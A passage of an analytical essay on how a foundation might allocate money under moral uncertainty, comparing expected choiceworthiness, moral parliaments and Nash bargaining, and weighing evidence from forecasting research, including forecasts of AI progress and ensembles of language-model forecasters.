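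This assumes that a unit of value on B's scale is worth the same as one on A's. If B's unit is worth ten of A's, a dollar scores 4 on AI and 3.22 on pandemics, so AI gets all the money. Pandemic work wins only if B's unit is worth between about 0.64 and 3.5 of A's. Philosophers disagree about whether this exchange rate exists and how to find it. MacAskill and his co-authors therefore treat the rule as a default and use others when the views don't provide enough information, for example because one of them only ranks the options.

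The foundation could instead rescale the scores so that they cover the same range under each view. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A grant-maker is unsure whether animals matter morally. Giving cash to poor people scores 10 whether or not animals matter. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 if animals matter and 0 if they don't, and eradicating a certain disease scores 15 if they matter and 9 if they don't. If the grant-maker gives the two views equal credence and rescales their scores, the disease project wins.

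Then somebody applies for money to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals, which scores -50 if animals matter and 0 if they don't. The grant-maker would never fund this, but the application widens the first view's range of scores from 10 points to 70. Rescaling now reduces that view's influence over the other three choices, so cash wins. The grant-maker can prevent this by first discarding any application that scores worse than another on one view and no better on the other.

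Maximizing expected choiceworthiness also tends to give everything to one cause. Without the pandemic project, vaccines would get all $100 million even if A's credence were only 51 per cent. Diminishing returns can justify a split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suspect that people who feel strongly that they should split a donation either have diminishing returns in mind or are mistaken.

### Votes and lotteries

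The foundation could avoid comparing scales by acting on the view it finds most credible. Vaccines would then get everything, which is worth 100 to A and nothing to B. But the result depends on how finely the foundation divides the views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 10 per cent credence in egoism, the view that people should serve only their own interests, and 90 per cent in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions. Each version has only 9 per cent, so under this rule she should act as an egoist.

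Choosing the option with the most total credence behind it solves this problem, because all ten versions can support the same action. But this rule also ignores how strongly each view favours its option, and it would still give vaccines the whole budget.

Newberry and Ord prefer a moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom first suggested. View A sends 60 imaginary delegates and view B sends 40. They negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Without a deal, A's delegates expect a 60 per cent chance of getting everything, worth 60 on average, and B's delegates expect a 40 per cent chance, worth 40. Both groups do better by agreeing to vote for pandemic work.

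The foundation then adopts the option with the most votes. If A's delegates knew this, they could ignore B, so the method works only because the delegates are imaginary and can be assumed to be wrong about the rules.

A parliament can also give inconsistent answers. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three projects X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. If the foundation compares two projects at a time, its choice depends on which pair it considers. Combining all its decisions into one vote would remove the problem, but nobody could work out the result.

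The negotiation rules are also vague. A's delegates might demand some vaccine money before they agree to the pandemic project, and Newberry and Ord don't specify how much the delegates would get.

### Bargaining and the fallback

A formula from the mathematician John Nash gives an exact answer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a representative for each view and calculate how much each would gain compared with a fallback, which is what happens if they fail to agree. The weighted version of the formula raises each gain to the power of the view's credence and multiplies the results. In the example, the foundation picks the division of money that maximizes:

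(value to A − A's fallback)^0.6 × (value to B − B's fallback)^0.4

This needs no exchange rate between the views. If B's values were all ten times as large, every product would grow by the same factor, so the best choice would stay the same.

If the fallback is that nobody gets anything, all the money goes to pandemic work, which each view values at 70. Moving $1 million of it to vaccines would raise A's value by 0.3 and lower B's by 0.7, which would reduce the product of the two values.

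If the fallback is the plain split, A's representative has a stronger position. Agreeing to fund only pandemic work would gain her 10 and B's representative 30, so she has less to lose if the talks fail. The formula then gives about $12 million to vaccines and $88 million to pandemic work.

| Rule | Vaccines | AI | Pandemics | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split | $60m | $40m | $0 | 60 | 40 |
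| Most credible view | $100m | $0 | $0 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal units | $0 | $0 | $100m | 70 | 70 |
| Weighted bargaining, fallback of nothing | $0 | $0 | $100m | 70 | 70 |
| Weighted bargaining, fallback of the split | $12m | $0 | $88m | 74 | 61 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks for when bargaining fails, including doing nothing, the worst available outcome for each view, and a lottery that picks which view to follow, with each view's chance equal to the credence in it. They see no compelling reason to choose one over the others, because the bargaining is only a metaphor and nothing would actually happen if it failed.

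Another objection concerns lotteries. If the pandemic project didn't exist and the fallback were nothing, the 60/40 split that many people find attractive would be optimal under Nash's formula, but so would a weighted coin toss for the whole $100 million. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin.

The formula can also put a risk-averse view at a disadvantage. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd describes a donor with 60 per cent credence in a risk-averse view that favours health charities and 40 per cent in a risk-neutral view that favours future generations. If the fallback is a lottery, the health view's representative accepts a smaller share to avoid the chance of getting nothing, and health charities receive about half the money.

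The answer can also change if someone considers two decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two views. On one, the donation matters most and should go towards preventing extinction, while on the other, not killing matters most. If she lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, she scores 9 out of 10 on both views. If she bargains over each decision separately, the formula recommends tossing a fair coin for each, which gives an average score of 0 on both views.

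A foundation that bargains over one grant at a time would miss similar trades between grants. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) suggest in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that people consider together all the decisions they can make now. That would let Jenny find the compromise, but a foundation can decide on one grant, a year's budget or a ten-year plan, so it would still have to choose which of these to bargain over.

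In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In their paper published in 2024, they were more favourable to bargaining and found neither approach clearly better.

### Giving each view its own money

In *Wheeling and dealing*, a report for the Happier Lives Institute, Plant (2022) starts by giving each view a share of the resources in proportion to its credence. Lloyd and the 2025 paper do the same. Each view's representative can spend her share as she likes and makes a deal only if she gains from it. The proportional split is the natural fallback because it remains in place if the representatives make no deal.

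This settles the choice of fallback by assuming that a 60 per cent credence entitles a view to 60 per cent of the money. One critic of Plant's report thought a theory of moral uncertainty should derive this result instead of starting from it. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that a donor torn between two causes should split her money, but they also argue that their rule needs no common scale for comparing value across views, and that it stops a view with very little credence from dominating the allocation just because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. They think these advantages might persuade people who don't share the intuition.

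They use Nash's formula without raising each view's gain to the power of its credence, because the credences already set each view's share. In the example, this gives about $5 million to vaccines and $95 million to pandemic work. Lloyd uses a different bargaining method, which also works for views that don't judge risky options by their expected value.

Lloyd's representatives can trade time as well as money. In one of his examples, a young woman is unsure whether the world most needs her to do climate research or to donate to health charities. The climate representative could give the charity representative money in exchange for some of its share of her working hours. In a foundation, one programme could likewise give up part of its grant budget in return for more staff time. But if the woman can't do research part-time, the climate representative may be unable to afford all the hours it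 needs. The deal then fails, and the woman might take a well-paid job and divide her donations.

Some choices can't be divided, such as whether to approve a particular grant. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest settling them by a lottery in which each view's chance of winning equals its credence. They test this on someone with 10 per cent credence in a view on which she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. Under the lottery, there is a 10 per cent chance that she should push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to let the views' representatives bargain as if there would be a lottery, and then do whatever was most likely to win. Under this rule she doesn't push the man, but when the representatives can't find a compromise, a view with less support has no influence.

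Plant points out a problem with research into the views themselves. A foundation unsure whether to prioritize AI or poverty might want to study the question before it spends much. But each imaginary representative is already certain of her own view, so she would support the study only if she expected it to win her a larger share. Plant suggests adding some undecided representatives but doesn't work out how they would bargain.

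### When one project undoes another

Now suppose that view A favours faster AI development, because it could bring medical cures sooner, and view B favours slowing it down to allow more time for safety work. Each dollar spent on one side cancels a dollar spent on the other. Pandemic work is still worth 0.7 under both views.

Under a plain split, A's $60 million and B's $40 million have the same net effect as spending $20 million on faster development, which is worth 20 to A and -20 to B. The other $80 million cancels out. If both instead put everything into pandemic work, the result is worth 70 to each, a gain of 50 for A and 90 for B. When the split is the fallback, Nash's formula selects pandemic work with or without the credence weights.

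Kaczmarek and colleagues give a similar example in which a donor is torn between a view that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she divides her money equally between fertility treatment and contraception, the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both views, so under the bargain she gives all the money to nets.

Plant notes that a representative with £1,000 might refuse to compromise with an opponent who has only £1, because the opponent can do so little damage. In the AI example, A's representative would refuse to put everything into pandemic work if her view had more than 85 per cent of the credence. At 90 per cent, the plain split is already worth 80 to her.

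A smaller deal would still help both sides. Each could move $10 million to pandemic work, which leaves $80 million for faster development. The result is worth 94 to A instead of 80, and -66 to B instead of -80. As long as the money is divisible and both sides value some project, the representatives can redirect to it whatever they would have spent cancelling each other out.

Real AI projects are unlikely to cancel each other out so completely. A grant to an AI company and a campaign for regulation might each have effects that the other doesn't undo. The two sides may also want the same thing and disagree only about whether faster development is dangerous. Bargaining can still prevent waste in that case, but investigating the danger might help more, because it could show that one side's project is harmful by that side's own standards.

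### How views are counted

A foundation can change the result by dividing views too finely, even when the total credence behind each cause stays the same. The weighted version of Nash's formula avoids this. If the foundation splits view A, with 60 per cent credence, into two identical views with 30 per cent each, the product of their two terms equals the original term.

The unweighted version used in the 2025 paper lacks this protection. If the foundation extends it to three representatives by multiplying all three gains, A's gain counts twice. In the original example, the money for vaccines rises from about $5 million to $17 million, although nobody has changed their mind. The paper calls the choice between the two versions unimportant for its purposes, which is fair for its examples with two equally credible views, but the choice would matter to a foundation considering more views.

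Lloyd mentions a related mistake in personal investment. People offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while people offered four share funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into shares. He thinks the intuition for splitting money between moral views holds up better on reflection.

### Taking advice instead of probabilities

These rules take the credences as given, but people also disagree about facts and often can't say how likely each other's whole outlook is to be right. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes working out the best plan under each worldview and then combining the plans, for example by giving each worldview a share of the resources. The usual approach is to combine the worldviews' probabilities first and then choose one plan.

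Suppose one adviser is sure that powerful AI will arrive soon and that only regulation can make it safe. Another is sure that it will arrive late and that only technical research will help. A foundation that averages their answers gives each date and each remedy a 50 per cent chance. If it then treats the two questions as unrelated, it assigns a 25 per cent chance that AI arrives soon and technical research makes it safe, a combination that both advisers reject. Under Ngo's method, the foundation would instead fund part of each adviser's plan. An analyst could also avoid the error by keeping each adviser's answers together, but Ngo is mainly concerned with cases where people lack the time or understanding to merge worldviews properly.

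Ngo would judge a worldview more by the quality of its advice than by the accuracy of its probabilities. An overconfident adviser may give inaccurate probabilities but still rank the options correctly. Another may be wrong more often than conventional experts but notice good opportunities that they miss. He concedes that advice is harder to check than predictions. Someone may get career advice about a dozen fields but enter only one, so she never learns how good the rest of the advice was.

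On LessWrong, the commenter who argued that most worldviews include strong claims about only a few things thought Ngo's method was a move in the wrong direction, because it treats each worldview as indivisible when people could combine specific claims from different worldviews. Ngo replied that broad worldviews can conflict even on subjects they hardly cover. An environmentalist may know little economics and a free-market advocate little ecology, yet each expects the details to support their view.

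In an AI safety example they discussed, one researcher believes that the conditions that would make AI easy to control can't all hold at once, and another that a method which solves most problems will solve this one too. The commenter would keep both claims, accept that one of them must fail for AI, and try to find out which. Ngo agreed that people shouldn't force the two claims into a single set of probabilities. This is good advice for research, but a foundation may have to spend its budget before anyone knows which claim fails, and Ngo's method at least gives it a way to do so.

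### How much the choice of rule matters

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built a Moral Parliament Tool that applies several rules to the same views and projects. In one test, its researchers based the parliament loosely on a 2019 survey of effective altruists and gave two-thirds of the seats to utilitarians of various kinds. The parliament divided money among nine hypothetical projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare, and the prevention of global catastrophes.

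Following the most credible view strongly favoured preventing catastrophes. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI. A ranked vote, which always funds only one project, gave all the money to shrimp welfare. Approval voting, in which delegates support every option they find acceptable, spread the money more widely. Nash bargaining and a market in which each view spends its own share spread it the most. The general pattern was the same without the tool's usual assumption of diminishing returns.

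The results also depended on guesses about the projects. One of the hypothetical projects raises public awareness of threats to human survival to get safety laws passed. When the researchers made its potential benefits ten times as large, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining both came to favour it, but approval voting still didn't. The researchers had spent many hours choosing such numbers and found it hard to agree. They concluded that, for the views common among effective altruists, uncertainty about what the projects would achieve mattered at least as much as uncertainty about morality.

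## Whether the evidence from forecasting supports weighing many views

Rethink Priorities' researchers struggled to agree on what their hypothetical projects would achieve. Forecasting researchers have tested ways of handling such disagreement, and Karnofsky used their work to defend cluster thinking in his GiveWell post, citing the forecaster Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He argued that successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics usually combine several models and limit the influence of any one model. If one part of such a system gave a figure ten billion times as large as the others, he would suspect a coding error.

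### Foxes and hedgehogs

For almost 20 years, Tetlock asked about 280 experts, including economists, political scientists and journalists, to forecast political and economic events, and they made about 28,000 predictions. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored calibration, which is high if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. He also scored discrimination, which is high if people give much higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

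In the forecasting results that Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Qualifications, ideology and access to classified information made little difference, but style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs and another foxes, after an ancient Greek line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs, who applied one idea to many subjects and were unusually confident, did worse than random guessing. Foxes, who used many tools and sources and had more doubts, did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the simple rule as well.

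Foxes scored better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. They also learned more from surprises, changing their forecasts by 59 per cent of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs.

Tetlock's foxes resemble cluster thinkers, so their forecasting record gives Karnofsky some support. But formal statistical models, each a single explicit model, beat the foxes by a wide margin. Those models were fitted to past data, and nobody has such data for the value of colonizing space. Tetlock's results are therefore stronger evidence against confident people with one big theory than against calculation.

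Pooling also made the hedgehogs' forecasts much more accurate. Collins reports that their average forecast beat 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. A foundation might therefore do well by hiring people who each follow one model to its conclusion and then averaging their predictions.

Tetlock told Silver that foxes often do in their own heads what would otherwise take a whole group of hedgehogs. But considering many possibilities can also make forecasts worse. Tetlock had some experts split the question of whether Quebec would leave Canada into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities each expert gave should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and the foxes' was 2.09. The foxes could imagine every scenario and gave most of them too high a probability. Even after they scaled their figures back down, their accuracy had fallen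 to the hedgehogs' level.

The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in the same Cato Unbound discussion. Tetlock had tested whether people could predict events, while economists mostly try to predict what a policy would change. Cochrane thinks a few firm principles work better for that, because someone who mixes many perspectives gets lost in detail. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Cochrane chose successful predictions and didn't score hedgehogs' overall record on policy, so his argument is weak evidence for their approach. His distinction still matters to a funder, who needs to know what a grant would change and not just what is likely to happen.

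### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock later studied how much forecasters could improve. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which five teams answered hundreds of questions, mostly about world events one month to a year ahead. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, so lower scores are better.

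*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the project's combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. Pooling was not the only reason, because the project also gave some volunteers an hour of training and each year put the most accurate 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. Working in teams made people 23 per cent more accurate on average. About 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so most of them were not just lucky.

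Kokotajlo notes that when forecasters explained their reasoning, comparing the question with similar past cases was the only technique from the training that had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. This is the outside view, which cluster thinkers favour. Tetlock advises starting with the outside view and then adjusting it using the details of the case.

The superforecaster Dan Mayland describes doing this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He estimated what share of US ride-hailing trips would use self-driving cars in 2027. He began with the share in late 2024, 0.27 per cent, and assumed it would double each year. He then compared this with how quickly people had adopted other technologies, and imagined how he might be wrong. He settled on 2.2 per cent, while the median expert said 7.3 per cent.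 He used several perspectives to check and adjust one estimate rather than counting them as votes.

### Why averaging works

The benefit of averaging follows from an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby stated in 1994 for ensembles, which are groups of machine-learning models whose outputs engineers combine. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply it to forecasts:

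crowd's squared error = average squared error of its members − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each forecast and the crowd's average. Each person's error is the distance from their forecast to the crowd's average plus the distance from that average to the truth. Squaring this sum gives the two squared distances and a cross term. The cross terms cancel over the whole crowd because the distances above and below its average balance, so the identity holds.

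| Forecasts, if the truth is 10 | Crowd's average | Average squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 15 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 12, 14, 16 | 14 | 18.7 | 2.7 | 16 |

Members of the two crowds are about equally inaccurate. In the first crowd, one person guesses too low and two guess too high, so their errors mostly cancel. Everyone in the second crowd guesses too high, and averaging can't remove an error they all share.

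Diversity can never be negative, so on this measure a crowd is never worse than its average member, though it can easily be worse than its best one. In the second crowd, for example, the person who said 12 has a squared error of only 4. Adding a foolish opinion doesn't help. If somebody joins the first crowd and guesses 40, diversity rises from 14 to 168, but the crowd's squared error rises from 1 to 68. A cluster thinker therefore needs perspectives that are reasonably accurate and go wrong for different reasons.

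Equal weights are often hard to beat, even when some forecasters have better records than others. Suppose two forecasters make unrelated errors, with variances of 1 and 1.2. The ideal weights, about 55 and 45 per cent, give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.545, while equal weights give 0.55. Someone who fits the weights to a short record may mistake luck for skill. If she gives the better forecaster 80 per cent, the variance rises to 0.69. Fitted weights make more sense when the records are long or the forecasters differ greatly in skill, as superforecasters and other volunteers did.

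The same arithmetic shows how much one person can gain by averaging two of her own guesses. If the errors in those guesses have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the error variance by only 5 per cent. If she instead averages her guess with that of an equally good forecaster, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls by 40 per cent. These correlations are invented, but a cluster thinker who comes up with six perspectives alone will probably repeat some of the same mistakes in all six.

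Averaging can also make a forecast too cautious. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin for which every bias is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each concludes that the next flip has a two-thirds chance of being heads. Their average is also two-thirds, which is correct if both saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them and the chance is three-quarters.

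Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the pooled probability further from the middle. The Good Judgment Project extremized its official forecasts. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains that the project's superforecaster teams needed little or no extremizing because their members already had much of the same information.

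Extremizing is a problem for anyone who thinks forecasting research teaches moderation. If several perspectives rest on separate evidence and each makes the foundation's AI grant look slightly unpromising, the foundation should be more confident in declining it than any one of them would justify. But extremizing strengthens the conclusion the group already leans towards, and doesn't give more influence to someone who disagrees wildly with everyone else, so it is compatible with Karnofsky's limits on uncertain arguments.

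### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI have been a harder test. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and four of these concerned AI. Three were about language models' test results, and one was about whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred on these four questions an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. For the Olympiad result, reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

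Both groups expected too little progress, so their errors shared a direction, as in the table's crowd, whose members all guessed too high. But they overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide and making green hydrogen, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. Across all the resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

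The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. A cluster thinker who wants to give more weight to reliable advisers therefore can't yet use these accuracy scores to choose between optimists and pessimists about AI.

The institute has since surveyed a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The identity implies that, with this much disagreement, the panel's average should be considerably more accurate than a typical panelist's forecast, though it could still be far from the truth.

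One of the panel's forecasts looked too low before the survey closed. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, panelists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left.

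The same panel gave much later dates for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that can outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The panel's low forecasts for nearer events are only weak evidence that these dates are too late, because people can underestimate progress on a test and still be right that AI will take decades to master every non-physical occupation.

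Some groups have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were also almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research, but they underestimated performance in cybersecurity by 20 percentage points. They predicted annualized revenue of $16 billion for three leading AI companies, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

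The survey's respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, when the pace of progress was already clearer than it had been in 2022, so their success doesn't show that they were better forecasters than the tournament's participants. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Respondents overall predicted test scores better than real-world outcomes such as revenue, but a funder needs to predict the real-world effects of a grant.

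### When the forecasters are language models

A foundation could also ask several AI models for forecasts, which costs far less than recruiting a panel. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) summarizes an earlier study that found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the median forecast of 12 language models and that of 925 people. The comparison covered only 31 questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

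The models may also make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters reduces the error variance by about 15 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by about 53 per cent if it is 0.2. At 0.77, averaging any number of models would reduce the variance by at most 23 per cent.

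The contrast with people may be smaller than it looks. When an event that deserved a 60 per cent chance doesn't happen, every good forecaster errs in the same direction, so some correlation between their errors is unavoidable. The models in this test are old, but Aitchison and colleagues found the same problem in newer ones. Several of the five models they tested on 113 questions gave very similar forecasts. A second forecast from the same model added little, just as a person's second guess adds little to their first.

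Aitchison and colleagues' best team of five forecasts came from four different models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 possible teams using the same questions on which they scored it, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates that team's result. They regard the ranking of the models' contributions as more reliable than the exact numbers.

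Choosing only the best models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model got the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. These questions were not forecasts, but a foundation that polls several models about a grant could also count one shared error many times.

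### Pooling predictions and pooling decisions

In an online discussion of the optimizer's curse, a commenter raised a more basic objection to Karnofsky's use of this research, which is that the forecasting studies combine predictions and score their accuracy, while cluster thinking combines recommendations about what to do. Karnofsky wrote that he was arguing for better decisions, not for correct beliefs.

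Pooling forecasts and counting recommendations can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an AI safety project costs the same as a vaccination programme that would save 300 lives. Five forecasters estimate the chance that the project prevents a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. Four say zero, and one says one in a million. The average is one in five million, which equals 1,600 lives saved in expectation, so a funder who maximizes expected value using the pooled forecast chooses the safety project. But if each forecaster recommends an option based on their own estimate and the funder follows the majority, the funder chooses the vaccines, which four of the five recommend.

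Averaging made the largest claim only five times smaller, and that claim still dominated the decision. Karnofsky wants to limit the weight any one view gets, but that limit comes from combining the views' recommendations, which the forecasting studies didn't test.

Karnofsky could reply that forecasters often limit the influence of outliers too. The median in this example is zero, so a funder who used it would also choose the vaccines. Collins notes that removing extreme forecasts tends to make an average more accurate. This is some evidence for distrusting a lone extreme estimate, especially on subjects where such estimates have usually been wrong. But expected value depends on how large the extreme estimate is, and the median ignores that. On the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the people who expected fast progress were closer to the truth, and taking the median gave them little influence.

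The scoring of these tournaments also makes them a poor test of how well people estimate very small probabilities. The Good Judgment Project's questions were chosen so that a sensible answer would lie between 10 and 90 per cent. If one person gives a catastrophe a one in a million chance, another gives it one in a billion, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by a few trillionths, but their estimates of the expected value of preventing it differ by a factor of a thousand. An excellent forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that someone can make the estimates that decide a grant to prevent such a catastrophe.

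The strength of the objection depends on what cluster thinking is for. If it is a practical way of approximating the action with the highest expected value, evidence that pooling makes estimates more accurate is relevant, though indirect. Such evidence could not support the claim that a huge benefit should have limited influence even when everyone has its probability right. Karnofsky mostly defends the first view, since he treats the limit on influence as protection against mistakes in the model.

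The research does support changing how the foundation estimates what its AI grant would achieve. The foundation could ask specialists and outsiders to estimate the important steps separately before discussing them, start from the record of similar projects, and find out which advisers rely on the same information. A sequence thinker could put these better estimates into her model, but she would still have to decide whether to act on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

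To test cluster thinking itself, researchers would have to compare funders' decisions. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that advocates in policy debates say beforehand what results they expect and what would make them admit they were wrong. Funders could do the same for each grant, record what each method would have recommended, and compare the results years later. This could work for grants that fund vaccines or train AI researchers, but it would work badly for grants meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, because the catastrophe usually wouldn't have happened even without the grant.

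## Whether limiting very large claims loses the most important ones

Funders can rarely check afterwards whether a grant prevented a catastrophe, so people on both sides of the dispute over limiting very large claims argue mostly from imagined cases. A limit keeps a foundation from spending its whole budget on the basis of an absurd argument just because enough lives are supposedly at stake. It may also make the foundation ignore the rare enormous claim that is true.

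### Wiblin's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised this problem in the comments on GiveWell's post. He imagined a cluster thinker who believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system. She compares a charity that tries to make space colonization more likely with one that helps people but has no expected effect on colonization. She gives the space charity five out of five for potential impact because the solar system is so large, but it loses once she weighs everything else.

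Scientists then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, which makes the universe 10²² times as large as she thought. The space charity already has the maximum score, so she still chooses the other charity, by about the same margin, even though leaving Earth has become vastly more important.

Wiblin thought cluster thinking probably improves people's median result, because it protects them from a single mistake in a calculation, but might lower their average result. He suspected that it generally fails by giving too little weight to something far more important than everything else, so most of its failures would come when people could have done the most good.

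Suppose a foundation makes 100 choices between a reliable grant that does one unit of good and a speculative grant that is claimed to do 1,000. One of the speculative claims is true, and the other 99 grants achieve nothing. Always choosing the reliable grant does 100 units of good. Always choosing the speculative one does 1,000, although its median result is zero. The advantage disappears if fewer than one claim in 1,000 is true. It also disappears if the failures do enough damage. If each of the 99 failures did 10 units of harm, the total would fall to 10. Wiblin's conjecture therefore depends on how often enormous claims are true and on what happens when they are false.

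Karnofsky agreed that both ways of thinking lead to peculiar behaviour, but he didn't accept that the cluster thinker's reaction was necessarily wrong. An ideal reasoner who maximizes expected value might react in the same way, because an estimate that contains almost no information should barely change her view, however large the estimate is. He also denied that cluster thinking improves the median outcome at the expense of the average. For example, acting on a drunk person's clever argument for jumping from a height has a bad average outcome as well as a bad typical one.

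He later gave figures from a worked example combining three models of an action's value. The combined median was 961 and the mean 5,289. Making one model far more optimistic but also far more uncertain lowered the median to 896 and barely raised the mean, to 5,310. Using a more robust model instead raised the mean to 11,674.

This supports Karnofsky, but Owen Cotton-Barratt found a weakness in the method. The method combines two models by multiplying their probability curves and taking the square root. If one curve is nearly flat, the result is close to the square root of the other curve, which makes extreme values more likely. If that other curve has a fat enough tail, adding a model that contains almost no information could raise the mean without limit. Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on the method with Karnofsky, agreed. So Wiblin could still be right about the average for some problems.

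Nick Beckstead's imagined nuclear meltdown poses the same problem on a smaller scale, since several trivial reasons could together outweigh it. Karnofsky's limit loosens as an argument becomes more certain, so the discovery of the galaxies could change the donor's decision if she had decent evidence that the space charity's work makes colonization more likely. Someone who has only imagined a meltdown could also ask an engineer before acting, and the answer would either strengthen the argument or refute it.

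### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks a woman for a dollar and promises to use it to save an astronomical number of lives. She thinks he is almost certainly lying, but she can't rule out that he is telling the truth. However small a probability she gives his promise, he can name a number of lives large enough to make paying look worthwhile. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any finite reward.

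Karnofsky thinks the donor should obviously refuse, but he finds this much less obvious when the probability is reliable. He would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, because it saves ten lives in expectation. He objects to the stranger's offer because nobody knows the probability, not because it is small. Some people justify refusing the stranger by capping how much any outcome can matter. Karnofsky thinks such a cap may be reasonable, but it would also make him refuse the reliable offer once N was large enough.

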